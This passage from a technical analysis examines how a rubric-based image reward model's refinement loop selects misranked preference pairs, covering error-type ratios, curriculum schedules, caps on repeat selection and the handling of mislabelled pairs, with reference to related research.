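| From round 9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4.8, 4.8 and 6.4 |

In whole pairs, that comes to about 10, 6 and 0, then 8, 5 and 3, and finally 5, 5 and 6. A selector can use these as fixed quotas or draw the type of each pair at random. Fixed quotas avoid the noise that random draws add in a sample this small. With random draws, about one round in seven in the middle phase would contain at most one high-reward error.

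The ratios from round 9 match the stated aim, since high-reward errors have the largest share. The early ratios don't, because small-margin errors get 60% of the places. Large-margin errors do get a bigger share early on than later, which may be what Kao and colleagues mean by emphasis.

The mismatch is greater when the number of errors of each type is taken into account. Suppose the reward misranks 90 of the 256 training pairs, which is close to the finished reward's error rate on the HPSv3 test pairs. If the selector computes the 30th percentile over these 90 errors, 27 have small margins and 63 have large ones. A uniform draw of 16 would contain about 5 small-margin and 11 large-margin errors. With the published ratios, each small-margin error is

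(0.6 / 27) / (0.4 / 63) = 3.5

times as likely to be drawn as each large-margin one. Any pool with a 30 to 70 split gives the same result. If the pool stayed the same for three rounds, Gemini would see about 73% of the small-margin errors at least once, but only 28% of the large-margin ones.

Kao and colleagues may have printed the two early ratios the wrong way round, but even if they were swapped, each small-margin error would still be 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as each large-margin error. To favour large-margin errors in this pool, the selector would have to give them more than 70% of the places.

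The result does depend on how the selector defines the types. The ten pairs sorted by hand earlier show how much:

| First check | Percentile taken over | Small and large errors | Chance of each small-margin error relative to each large-margin one |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | Misranked pairs | 2 and 5 | 3.75 |
| High reward | All pairs | 4 and 3 | 1.1 |
| Small margin | Misranked pairs | 3 and 5 | 2.5 |
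| Small margin | All pairs | 6 and 3 | 0.75 |

Only the last version favours large-margin errors, and only slightly. The early ratios match the stated aim only if small-margin errors outnumber large-margin ones by more than 3 to 2.

Label noise could justify starting with small-margin errors. In the relabelling experiment by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's labels differed from the original ones far more often on the largest errors than on near-ties. Kao and colleagues don't give this reason, and their initial selection of 256 pairs probably removes some of the bad labels.

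### Which rounds use which ratios

The published algorithm numbers its ten rounds from 0 to 9 and selects no pairs in the last one. If the schedule uses the same numbering, the ratios for round 9 never apply. On their project page, Kao and colleagues number the rounds from 1 to 10. If the schedule uses that numbering, the selector runs in rounds 1 to 9, and the late ratios apply only in round 9.

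| | Rounds numbered from 0 | Rounds numbered from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Selections with the early ratios | 3 | 2 |
| Selections with the middle ratios | 6 | 6 |
| Selections with the late ratios | 0 | 1 |
| Expected high-reward errors among all 144 selected pairs | 19 | 26 |

Kao and colleagues list 320 Gemini calls for writing rules, which suggests ten rounds of selection instead of nine, since diagnosing 16 pairs with two calls each takes 32 calls per round. The total may be only a rough estimate, because it doesn't include the calls that write the initial rubrics. Even if the tenth round did select pairs, no later round would fit weights to the resulting rubrics, so at most one selection with the late ratios could affect the reward.

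The late ratios didn't affect any of the published rubrics. Kao and colleagues print four sets of rubrics, covering two judge sizes and two datasets. They label both HPSv3 sets as round 3 and both PickScore sets as round 6. Every selection before the round-3 sets used the early ratios, which put no weight on high-reward errors. The round-6 sets also reflect three selections with the middle ratios, so about 10 of the 80 or 96 pairs behind them would be high-reward errors.

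This reading assumes that each set's label gives the round that produced it, and that the labels and the schedule number rounds the same way. If the labels start at 0 and the schedule at 1, the last selection before the round-3 sets would use the middle ratios and include about three high-reward errors. A selector that checks for small and large margins first could also pick pairs of high-scoring images in the early rounds, because it would count them as another type.

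The rubrics offer little evidence that the schedule produces finer criteria over time. The highest-weighted rubric in one round-6 set covers the material of well-known objects, such as the brushed steel of a DeLorean, while the round-3 set for the smaller judge includes a much broader requirement for a minimum level of technical quality. But the round-3 set for the larger judge already mentions skin pores and fabric weaves. The sets from different rounds also come from different datasets, which could explain the contrast.

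### Setting ratios from the current errors

It is easier to control priorities by choosing how much more likely each type of error should be than in a uniform draw. Let nₖ be the number of eligible errors of type k, and fₖ its over-sampling factor. The type then gets

16 fₖ nₖ / Σⱼ fⱼ nⱼ

of the 16 places. If every factor is 1, the draw is uniform on average. A factor of 2 makes each error of that type twice as likely to be drawn as an error with a factor of 1. The factors keep this meaning as the pool changes, whereas a fixed share of 40% can over-sample a type in one round and under-sample it in another.

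Factors of 2 or 3 are a sensible starting point. A misranked pair's weight in the loss varies by at most a factor of two, so a larger sampling factor must be justified by what the developer expects to learn from that type of error. Factors of zero are risky because the best rubric set may come early, as it did on the HPSv3 data.

Too many error types would make the quotas meaningless. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sorts preference pairs into a 3 × 3 grid by the complexity of the prompt and the clarity of the preference. The grid worked well for datasets of 30,000 to 100,000 pairs. With only 90 errors, each of the nine cells would contain an average of 10, and a round of 16 would include an average of fewer than two from each.

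Fixed ratios also need a rule for when a type runs short. The late ratios allot about six places to high-reward errors, but only three such errors may be left. Selecting the same pair twice in one round would mostly repeat the diagnosis, so the spare places should go to other types. *ToolRM* balances training pairs by source and preference strength, using a sampling method that takes every pair in the smallest group and spreads the remaining places as evenly as possible. For errors, dividing the spare places in proportion to fₖnₖ makes more sense, because an even split would over-sample the rarer of the remaining types.

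With over-sampling factors, shortages are uncommon because a type's quota shrinks with the number of eligible errors. The formula asks for more errors than a type contains only if

fₖ > Σⱼ fⱼ nⱼ / 16.

With 90 errors and factors of at least 1, the right side is never below 5.6, so factors of 2 or 3 can't cause a shortage. They can cause one late in a run, when few eligible errors remain.

### Changing phase when progress stalls

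The round number is a poor guide to when the ratios should change, because one dataset may need two rounds to add the main criteria and another may need six. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) use a rule based on progress to train a language model on school mathematics. They test the model on 128 held-out problems after every 50 training updates. A result counts as an improvement only if it beats the best so far by more than 1.07 percentage points, their estimate of the noise. After two tests in a row without an improvement, training resumes from the best version of the model on harder problems.

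The same rule could work for rubrics, but it needs a larger validation set than the published loop seems to have. Kao and colleagues estimate 20,000 to 40,000 judge calls for validation. Scoring two images on 20 rubrics in each of ten rounds takes 400 calls per pair, so their estimate implies only 50 to 100 pairs. If two rubric sets disagree on 15 of 100 pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 3.9 points, so the rule would often respond to chance differences.

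With 1,000 pairs and the same rate of disagreement, the standard error falls to 1.2 points. Rescoring every rubric in each round would take 400,000 calls in total, but the loop can store the scores of rubrics it keeps. If five of the 20 rubrics are new in each later round, validation takes 130,000 calls in total. That would still add substantially to the cost of refinement, and a developer who can't afford it may do better with a fixed schedule.

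### A worked schedule

Suppose a developer has 1,000 validation pairs and wants to favour large-margin errors first and high-reward errors later. The selector checks for high rewards before margins, but it computes the margin percentile over all misranked pairs, including the high-reward ones. The developer chooses factors of 1, 2 and 1 for small-margin, large-margin and high-reward errors in the first phase, and 1, 1 and 3 in the second. The second phase begins after two rounds without an improvement of more than one point.

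Validation accuracy in the first five rounds is 58.1%, 60.6%, 62.3%, 62.8% and 62.1%. Round 4 beats round 3 by only half a point, and round 5 is lower, so the phase changes before round 5 selects any pairs. The loop goes back to the round-3 rubrics, whose scores it has stored, and sorts their errors again. The quotas for the first selection in each phase are:

| | Small-margin | Large-margin | High-reward |
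|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in round 1 | 22 | 50 | 18 |
| Factor | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pairs selected | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| Errors at the phase change | 20 | 34 | 22 |
| Factor | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Pairs selected | 3 | 4 | 9 |

In round 1, the products of factor and count are 22, 100 and 18, which total 140. Large-margin errors get 16 × 100 / 140 = 11.4 places, small-margin errors 2.5 and high-reward errors 2.1. Rounding down leaves one place unfilled, which goes to the small-margin type because it has the largest remainder. The selector recalculates the quotas in every round.

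Suppose only five of the 22 high-reward errors are still eligible at the phase change. The products become 20, 34 and 15, and the quotas are 5, 8 and 3. The selector can still fill every quota, and each eligible high-reward error is still roughly three times as likely to be drawn as an error of another type.

Selecting by progress doesn't guarantee that the next phase will help, so the loop should still store the best rubrics, as the published version does, and return them even if every later round is worse.

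### Do responsive schedules work better?

In mathematics experiments, Li and colleagues compare three ways of scheduling training problems by difficulty, which they measure by the model's success rate over eight attempts. Two versions update the difficulties as the model trains. One always uses problems of medium difficulty for the current model, while the staged version moves from easy problems towards harder ones when progress stalls. The third, fixed version sorts the problems from easy to hard once, before training.

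| Training method | Mean test accuracy over three runs |
|---|---|
| All problems, without selection | 64.4% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 65.2% |
| Medium problems, with updated difficulties | 64.5% |
| Staged, up to moderately hard problems | 65.9% |
| Staged, after 100 more updates on the hardest group | 64.1% |

In a separate run without selection, only 56 of the 270 problems that began in the medium group were still there at the end. Even so, the fixed order did better than continually choosing medium problems. Updating the difficulties was not enough without also moving towards harder problems, and moving too far removed the gain. The staged version beat the fixed order in all three runs, but by only 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4 points. Li and colleagues report the other methods' best test results during training, which slightly favours those methods in the comparison.

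*HS-STAR* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reallocates a language model's attempts at mathematics problems while creating preference pairs. The model has an average of eight attempts per problem. The method uses three of them to estimate the problem's difficulty, combining the correctness of the answers with a reward model's scores for the reasoning steps. It then gives all the remaining attempts to "boundary" problems, which are neither reliably solved nor hopeless for the current model. If half the problems qualify, each gets ten more attempts. Finally, the method pairs correct answers with incorrect ones and trains the model on them with DPO.

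After three iterations, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model had these average scores on seven benchmarks:

| Problems that get the extra attempts | Average score |
|---|---|
| All problems equally | 45.7% |
| Boundary only | 47.5% |
| Easy and boundary | 47.2% |
| Boundary and hardest | 46.0% |
| Easy only | 44.2% |
| Hardest only | 42.2% |

Concentrating on the hardest problems lowered the score by 3.5 points compared with splitting the budget equally. Part of the reason is specific to this method. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no correct answer to pair with the failures, so the attempts produce no preference data. A rubric loop avoids this because a misranked image pair can always go to Gemini, but it can still waste part of its sample on errors that no rubric will fix.

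Three attempts also gave the best balance between estimating difficulty and using the estimates. More attempts gave better estimates but left too few for the boundary problems. Basing difficulties on 100 attempts per problem raised the final score by only 0.4 points, so a selector can benefit from imperfect categories.

The closest comparison for reward models is *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trains them on text preferences in four stages. Its schedule is fixed, and it controls difficulty by changing how the pairs are made. The first stage uses answers that a language model was instructed to make good or bad. The two middle stages pair an ordinary answer with a deliberately bad or good one. The last stage pairs two ordinary answers, which are often close in quality. An AI judge labels these ordinary pairs, and the instructions determine the labels for the rest.

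Their responsive schedule uses the reward model's own scores. Before each stage, the current model scores the remaining pairs, and the quarter with the largest absolute margins becomes the next stage. The table compares the schedules by training a language model against each reward model. It gives the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's, averaged over three tasks:

| Base model | Ordinary pairs, no schedule | Ordinary pairs, responsive | Mixed pairs, responsive | Mixed pairs, fixed |
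|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 83.0% | 87.7% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 87.7% | 90.0% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 91.3% | 93.0% | 94.7% | 96.0% |

Sorting ordinary pairs by the current model's margins helped all three base models. Once the data contained a planned mixture of difficulties, however, the responsive schedule did no better than the fixed one. Most differences on individual tasks were within two or three points, too small to favor either schedule. The responsive schedule also required the model to score the remaining data before each stage. A well-designed fixed schedule therefore seems to be a strong baseline.

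The fixed stages also overlapped more in difficulty than the responsive ones. Lin, Li and colleagues suggest that some variety within each stage may help a model generalize. This is another reason to sample every type of error instead of giving high-reward errors zero weight at first.

Adjusting sampling to the model's progress can reduce the amount of training more than it improves accuracy. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a schedule that replaces questions with harder ones as the model masters them. With 13,100 questions per pass, the schedule beat random sampling with 100,000, but it only matched two simpler filters that also used 100,000 questions and left out the easier ones. When it had a larger pool to choose from, it beat those filters too, with a similar amount of training per pass.

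An adaptive schedule can also optimize the wrong thing. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) tested methods that learn during training which mathematics questions currently give the most useful signal. The models learned the training questions faster than with uniform sampling but did worse on AIME 2025, a competition the methods weren't selecting for. Uniform sampling may have reached valuable questions that the adaptive methods neglected. This result is a reason to judge a rubric loop's schedule by validation accuracy rather than by how quickly it corrects the training pairs.

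### Easy to hard or hard to easy

Curriculum learning usually means training on easy examples before hard ones. The idea is that clear examples give a model a sound starting point, and that it can then learn more from subtle or noisy ones. The experiments by Lin, Li and colleagues support this order for reward models:

| Order of the data | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 91.0% | 93.3% |
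| Gradually changing ratio of easy to hard pairs | 86.0% | 88.3% |
| The same four stages, shuffled | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| Hard to easy | 79.3% | 81.0% |

These are again average win rates over three tasks. Reversing the order lowered the win rate by about 12 points, making it worse than training on ordinary pairs without a schedule. The gradually changing ratio is most like the schedule for the rubric loop. Its lower score is only weak evidence against changing ratios, because that version also lacked the pairs of medium difficulty, so both its data and its order were different.

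Easy-to-hard schedules have also worked well for image generators. In *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models*, Croitoru and colleagues rank several images for each prompt with a reward model. They train first on pairs far apart in the ranking and then on closer ones, and report better results than other fine-tuning methods on nine benchmarks. In *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text to Image Generation*, Wang (2026) compares several schedules for prompts with multiple objects and relationships. An easy-to-hard schedule and one based on Gaussian sampling were among the best.

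Other evidence suggests that the order matters less than how training handles the hardest pairs. Gao and colleagues found that most of the benefit in their experiments came from leaving those pairs out. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep them but change the training method. They sort about 61,000 text pairs by the difference between the ratings that language models gave the two answers. They train with DPO on the easier pairs first, then train the model to imitate the preferred answers in the 7,387 hardest pairs and ignore the rejected ones.

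With a Llama 3 8B model, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, but lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard, another benchmark, from 20.4% to 16.6%. The cutoff also mattered a great deal. When about half the pairs counted as hard, the adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was only 3.8%. In a separate comparison, imitating the preferred answers in the hardest pairs gave a better adjusted win rate than either dropping those pairs or continuing with DPO.

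The argument for starting with hard cases is that they show most clearly what a model lacks, and that doing so saves time if the model has already mastered the easy ones. But always choosing the worst failure can make results worse. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) studies how to train models for users with different preferences, using intermediate users as steps toward the more difficult ones. When the method always targeted the user its existing models served worst, mean satisfaction fell from 0.365 to 0.208. Shuffling the intermediate steps also gave worse results.

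None of these studies directly shows the order in which a rubric loop should sample errors. Many of them leave pairs whose outputs are close in quality until later, whereas a large-margin error may involve an obvious difference that the current reward gets wrong. Starting with such errors would give Gemini both the reward's worst failures and the clearest examples.

The order of selection also has less influence in a rubric loop than in network training, because the regression always fits all the pairs together. Order still matters because it determines which rubrics Gemini writes before progress stalls, and each new rubric changes which errors remain. Large-margin errors with an obvious cause should come early, but those that look like bad labels should wait for a second opinion.

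## Excluding pairs that are selected again and again

Some pairs stay misranked no matter how many rubrics the loop adds, so they can be selected in many rounds. Kao and colleagues therefore exclude a pair once it has been selected more than four times, mainly to keep the loop from getting stuck on mislabeled pairs. Mislabeled pairs do become more common among the errors as a reward improves. But the four-selection limit takes effect too late to exclude many of them, and a high selection count is only weak evidence that a pair is mislabeled.

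### Why bad labels build up

A mislabelled pair looks like an error when the reward ranks its outputs correctly. As the reward improves, it corrects real errors but disagrees with more of the wrong labels. Let e be the share of pairs on which the reward really prefers the worse output, and η the share of labels that are wrong. If the two are unrelated, the share of misranked pairs with wrong labels is

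η(1 − e) / (η(1 − e) + (1 − η)e).

The table applies this to 256 pairs. The middle columns assume that 5% of the labels are wrong, and the last column shows how the share changes if 20% are.

| True error rate | Errors with correct labels | Errors with wrong labels | Share with wrong labels | Share if 20% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 85 | 8 | 9% | 32% |
| 25% | 61 | 10 | 14% | 43% |
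| 15% | 36 | 11 | 23% | 59% |
| 5% | 12 | 12 | 50% | 83% |

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a random draw of 16 errors contains on average between one and two mislabelled pairs at the start, and almost four once the true error rate has fallen to 15%. Half the errors are mislabelled pairs when the true error rate equals the share of wrong labels.

The published rubric reward probably stays near the top of this table. It misranks 36% of the HPSv3 test pairs, which is close to the first row if 5% of the labels are wrong. The problem is bigger for a more accurate reward. Wrong labels also build up more slowly if they fall mostly on close pairs, because the reward matches many of them by chance.

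*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF with randomly swapped labels. It took 16% swapped labels to halve one model's average margin and 33% to halve another's. Mining can turn 5% wrong labels in the full data into 23% among the selected pairs, which is within that range. Training only on the selected pairs could therefore do real damage, even when the dataset as a whole is safe to train on.

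Pan and colleagues warn that reward models tend to memorize noisy preferences. A cap on how often a pair is selected can't remove those pairs unless the selector uses held-out scores to find errors, as described earlier.

### When the published cap acts

Taken literally, "more than four times" allows five selections, so a pair is excluded from the sixth round only if it was selected in each of the first five. The settings list a maximum of 4 repeats, which could also mean that a pair can be selected only four times.

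In the pool of 90 errors assumed earlier, 27 have small margins. If a pair's margin stays small, the selector draws it with probability 9.6/27 = 0.36 in each of the three early rounds and 8/27 = 0.30 in each of the next six. Over the nine rounds, the pair is drawn 2.8 times on average and has a 12% chance of being drawn five or more times. Some pairs reach five draws only in the last round, when excluding them no longer has any effect. A cap of five draws per pair would free about one of the 144 places in the whole run, and a cap of four would free about four.

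The cap has even less effect on large-margin errors. The selector draws each of these 63 pairs only 0.8 times on average, and the chance that it draws a given pair five or more times is well below 0.1%. The cap therefore removes mainly small-margin errors. The largest-margin errors stay in the pool, and their labels looked the most suspicious in the relabelling by Wang, Zheng and colleagues.

The cap on repeated selections can't have affected the published HPSv3 rubrics unless the selector repeats pairs within a round. Those rubrics come from round 3, after at most three selections, so no pair could otherwise have been drawn more than three times. The PickScore rubrics come from round 6. If the rounds are numbered from 0, six selections came before them, and there is roughly a one in ten chance that the cap excluded any small-margin errors from the sixth. If the rounds are numbered from 1,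 only five selections came first, and the cap had no effect. Kao and colleagues don't report a run without the cap, so there is no direct evidence that it helps.

### Choosing a cap

A cap should depend on how often a pair that stays misranked is likely to be selected. If the selector draws k pairs a round from n eligible errors of one type, each pair has a k/n chance of being drawn in a round, so one that stays misranked for T rounds is drawn Tk/n times on average. The table uses six selections, the most that could have preceded the published PickScore rubrics.

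| Pairs drawn from each pool | Average draws | Chance of 2 or more | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 90 | 1.1 | 29% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 8 of 27 | 1.8 | 57% | 25% | 1% |
| 3.2 of 5 | 3.8 | 97% | 87% | 30% |

The last row could describe high-reward errors late in a run, when only five remain. A cap of five selections per pair would have little effect except in that case. For the first two pools, a cap of two would exclude pairs early enough to save places in the sample.

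The cost of a low cap is that it gives up on some pairs that another diagnosis would have fixed. Suppose 70% of the errors are fixable, and each diagnosis fixes a fixable pair with a probability of 30%. After each failure, it becomes more likely that the pair can't be fixed at all:

| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the pair is fixable | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 21% |
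| 1 | 62% | 19% |
| 2 | 53% | 16% |
| 3 | 44% | 13% |
| 4 | 36% | 11% |

The decline is gradual, so a pair that has failed twice is still worth another attempt if nothing better is available, but a better pair usually is. Six rounds of 16 provide 96 places, enough to diagnose each of the 90 errors once. But with the published ratios, the selector would draw each small-margin error about twice in six rounds and never draw 57% of the large-margin ones. Choosing the least-selected pairs first within each type would avoid many of these repeats, and giving large-margin errors a larger share would avoid the rest.

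Counting failed attempts is also better than counting selections. An attempt fails if the pair is still misranked after the loop has scored the new rubrics and refitted the weights. If a pair leaves the error list after a diagnosis and returns four rounds later, the first diagnosis may have found a useful criterion that other criteria outweighed after later refits.

### Why a pair stays misranked

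A pair can persist for several reasons, and most of them don't justify another diagnosis:

| Cause | What happens if the loop tries again | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | Gemini invents another reason for a false preference | A corrected label |
| People really disagree | Gemini explains one side's taste as a general rule | Several labels, kept as a split |
| The judge can't see the difference | A correct rubric gets similar scores on both images | A stronger judge |
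| The loop hasn't found the criterion | A new diagnosis may find it | Another attempt |

Only the last cause is a reason to diagnose the same pair again. Even then, if Gemini has already found the criterion but too few pairs support it for it to receive a weight, another diagnosis would mostly produce the same rubric in different words.

Selection counts can't distinguish these causes. If four pairs persist for different reasons but stay in the same error type, the selector is equally likely to draw each of them. Even a pair that stays misranked throughout the run probably has a correct label. The first row of the earlier table has 85 correctly labelled errors and 8 mislabelled ones. If the loop corrects 15% of the first group in each round and none of the second, about 20 correctly labelled errors remain after nine rounds, so 8 of the 28 remaining pairs, or 29%, are mislabelled.

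The loop's own records hold better clues. If the rubrics written for a pair get nearly equal scores on its two images, the judge probably can't see the difference. If those rubrics separate the images but get no weight, the rest of the data doesn't support them. If the diagnoses give unrelated reasons for the human choice, there may be no good reason to find. These checks need no extra judge calls, because the scores and diagnoses already exist.

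### What one label can show

Even a perfect reward model would often fail to identify a wrong label. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) consider a label that is equally likely to be intact or reversed, on a pair whose true margin d is known. The best possible test for a reversal is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|), which is 45% at a margin of 0.2, 27% at 1 and 5% at 3. They also prove that finding every reversed label among n pairs requires margins that grow in proportion to log n. If a fixed share of the pairs have margins below some constant, the probability of classifying every label correctly falls to zero as the dataset grows.

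Reversed labels are usually much rarer than intact ones, which makes small errors even less suspicious. If a share η of labels are reversed and the model contradicts a label by a margin of m, the odds that the label is reversed are

η e^m / (1 − η).

| Size of the error, m | Chance of a reversed label, η = 5% | Chance of a reversed label, η = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 23% |
| 1 | 13% | 40% |
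| 3 | 51% | 83% |
| 5 | 89% | 97% |

If 5% of labels are reversed, an error must have a margin of about −3 before its label is more likely than not to be reversed. The formula assumes that the model's probabilities are correct, so it overestimates the chance of a reversal early in refinement, when important criteria are still missing.

A second human label helps more than reusing the first. Suppose the reward's true error rate is 15% and every annotator picks the better image 84% of the time, as estimated earlier from published agreement. Just over half of the pairs where the reward disagrees with the label are then mislabeled. If a second annotator disagrees with the first, the chance that the first label is wrong rises to 85%. If they agree, it falls to 17%. The second label is less reliable on close pairs, so it changes this chance less.

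### Following the margin over time

In *RMO*, Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) propose filtering pairs by how their margins change during training. They train a proxy model on the full set of text preferences and compare each pair's margin before and after. They remove a pair if its margin was negative under the original model and became more negative after training. Training on a pair normally raises its margin, so a fall suggests that the rest of the data has a strong opposite effect.

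The trend in a pair's margin can distinguish pairs that a selection count treats alike. Suppose Gemini has diagnosed two pairs three times each. Over successive rounds, the first pair's margins were −0.9, −0.5 and −0.2, and the second's were −0.4, −0.8 and −1.3. A cap on selections would exclude both at the same time, although the first is close to being fixed. Since a rubric reward's scale can change between rounds, the loop should divide each margin by the sum of the rubric's weights before comparing margins.

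A correctly labelled pair can also have a falling margin. If a reward model learns to favour realistic lighting before it learns to count objects, the margin will fall at first on a pair whose rejected image has better lighting but the wrong number of objects. Answer length can also distort the original margins in *RMO* if they are differences in total log-probability, as they are in its batching step. Longer answers have lower totals, so a margin may be negative only because people preferred the longer answer.

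Ru and colleagues then thin out pairs whose margins are still small after training. As printed, their formula does the opposite. It keeps a pair with probability

0.5 [1 − tanh((x − τ)/γ)],

where x is the absolute margin, τ is a threshold and γ controls how sharp the cutoff is. With τ = 14 and γ = 1, this keeps nearly every pair with a margin near zero and drops nearly every pair with a margin of 30. Changing the minus sign before tanh to a plus gives the behaviour that they describe.

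They tested the combined filter by training four small language models with DPO on HH-RLHF dialogues. GPT-4o compared each model's answers after training with its answers before. Filtering out 6% of the pairs raised the length-adjusted win rate by 2 to 4 points when the batches were random, but only by 0 to 1.6 points when the batches were arranged to contain varied margins. On one model, results peaked when the filter removed 10% of the data and declined beyond that.

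Ru and colleagues changed only the threshold for small margins, so the number of pairs with falling margins was the same at every filtering level. Their experiments therefore support moderate filtering but don't show how much the falling-margin rule contributes.

### Asking a second model

Collaborative Reward Modeling, the method in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trains two reward models that select data for each other. It builds on the finding that noisy pairs are hard to fit. Over several passes through HH-RLHF, some pairs keep a high loss. For others, the loss swings widely and predictions are nearly random, and people also struggle to tell which response is better in many of these pairs.

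In each training batch, both models compute the margin of every pair, and each selects the pairs with the highest margins for the other to train on. Each model drops a share of the batch equal to the estimated rate of bad labels, so with an estimate of 20%, it passes on 80%. The method also orders the data from large margins to small ones, which keeps the two models at a similar level.

The table gives average accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after random reversal of some training labels:

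| Labels reversed | Standard training | Best other method for noisy labels | Collaborative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.4% | 74.1% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 70.0% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 63.4% | 62.3% | 68.2% |

The gain with 0% of labels reversed suggests that the original data already contained harmful pairs, though ordering the pairs from easy to hard may account for part of the gain. The benefit varies a lot between tests. With 40% of the HH-RLHF labels reversed, accuracy rose by 9.9 points on RewardBench but by only 1.1 points on HH-RLHF's own test pairs. A version in which each model filtered its own data did worse than the full method, probably because this reinforces the model's existing mistakes.

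This rejection is temporary, because a pair that both models leave out of one batch can return in the next pass, when its margin may be higher. A selection cap excludes a pair permanently. However, the method leaves out the low-margin pairs that error mining is meant to find, including any that are correctly labelled but unusual. It makes sense for choosing what a network trains on, but applied directly to a rubric loop, it would remove most of the pairs available for diagnosis.

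In a rubric loop, the developer could build a second set of rubrics from separate pairs and use it to score the pairs that the first set keeps misranking. If the second set ranks a pair correctly, it may contain the criterion that the first set lacks, and the loop can borrow that criterion without another diagnosis. If both sets misrank the pair, a bad label becomes more likely. The second set should preferably use a different judge, since two sets with the same judge share its blind spots.

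### Boosting

Older machine-learning methods had the same trouble with persistent errors. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, trains a series of simple classifiers and gives more weight to the examples that the latest one got wrong. If every classifier has a weighted error of 30%, an example that the first five all get wrong has about 13 times its original weight. A few mislabelled examples can then dominate the training.

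Freund later developed BrownBoost, which reduces the weight of an example once the remaining training is unlikely to correct it. This is more flexible than a fixed count because it accounts for the time left. A rubric loop could do the same by trying to correct a large error in round 2 but skipping it in round 8, when few rounds remain to find and test a new criterion.

### When a whole pool runs dry

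Sometimes the remaining pairs are poor material as a group, and a cap on individual pairs won't help. Xue, Liu and Hu (2026), in *ZOOWORK-SHOPRANKER*, had this problem when training models to rank products in online shopping searches. After a first stage of preference training, they mined the product pairs with the closest scores. Two language models from different families then judged each pair in both orders, and a pair was usable only if all four judgments favoured the same product.

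The first round of mining raised accuracy slightly on a set of easy development pairs, from 83.6% to 84.4%, but further rounds stalled. The share of mined pairs with an agreed label fell from 26% to 6%, so getting 100 usable labels took about 6,700 judgments, up from about 1,500. Xue and colleagues explain that training pushed the scores towards the extremes. The pairs that still had nearly equal scores were mostly two good products or two bad ones, which the judges also considered ties.

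The low yield may be partly due to one judge that rarely chooses a product. On 23,000 pairs that Xue and colleagues collected separately for a benchmark, one of the two judge families chose a product only 8.5% of the time, against 43% for the other. Requiring both to choose would have kept at most 8.5% of those pairs. With a third family added, all the judges declared a tie on 12,350 pairs, and judges chose different products on only 139. So no judge chose a product in most of the discarded pairs, though human shoppers might still have had a preference.

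The miner in this study selects near-ties whether or not they are misranked, so the fall from 26% to 6% doesn't predict the yield from large-margin errors, but it is a good reason to record the yield for each error type separately. If new annotators confirm a clear preference on 12 of the first 16 small-margin errors but only 3 of the latest 16, the selector should move places to another type, even if no pair has reached its cap.

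### Dropping, relabelling or waiting

Dropping a doubtful pair loses little and is often better than keeping a wrong label. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) examines models that make a choice after seeing labelled examples of similar cases. Wrong labels did more harm than missing examples because they removed correct evidence and also added evidence for a wrong answer. The paper recommends dropping an example when a person doubts its label. Dropping examples only because the model's output differed from their labels didn't help. Those examples guided individual decisions and weren't used for training, but the distinction between human doubt and model disagreement matters for mining too, since the reward model's ranking contradicts the label on every misranked pair.

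Correcting a label preserves information that dropping the pair would lose. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained reward models on different tenths of their data, sorted by average margin. The two lowest tenths gave accuracy below chance, and reversing their labels improved it considerably. They then reversed the lowest 10% of labels in the full dataset and used the resulting reward model to train a language model. GPT-4 compared its answers with those from a model trained with the ordinary reward:

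| Change to reward training | Harmlessness, wins and losses | Helpfulness, wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the lowest 10% of labels | 66% and 10% | 20% and 20% |
| Ask for larger margins on stronger preferences | 22% and 6% | 21% and 21% |
| Both of these | 59% and 6% | 28% and 16% |
| Soften all labels and ask for larger margins | 69% and 7% | 24% and 16% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Reversing labels made a large difference on harmlessness but none on helpfulness, perhaps because disagreements about helpfulness more often reflect taste. Softening the labels, which replaces a certain preference with a probable one, worked about as well and didn't require deciding which labels were wrong. But it barely reduces the influence of pairs that the model confidently misranks. If the target probability is 0.9 instead of 1, a pair to which the model gives a probability of 0.05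 still has a gradient of size 0.85 instead of 0.95 with respect to the reward difference. Most of the effect is on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, because training stops pushing their probabilities above 0.9.

Other methods change the influence of individual pairs. Luo and colleagues give each pair a reliability weight between 0 and 1. At 1 the label is used as given, at 0.5 it is ignored and at 0 it is reversed. Pairs keep full weight unless the model strongly contradicts them, and the weights are updated throughout training. The resulting language model's win rate didn't fall as the share of reversed labels rose from 10% to 30%. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) takes a similar approach but allows for ties, using each pair's margin to divide the pair's influence between keeping the label, reversing it and treating the outputs as equal. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5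 model, it beat ROPO, which can discard pairs but not reverse them, on six of seven benchmarks, by 0.2 to 17 points.

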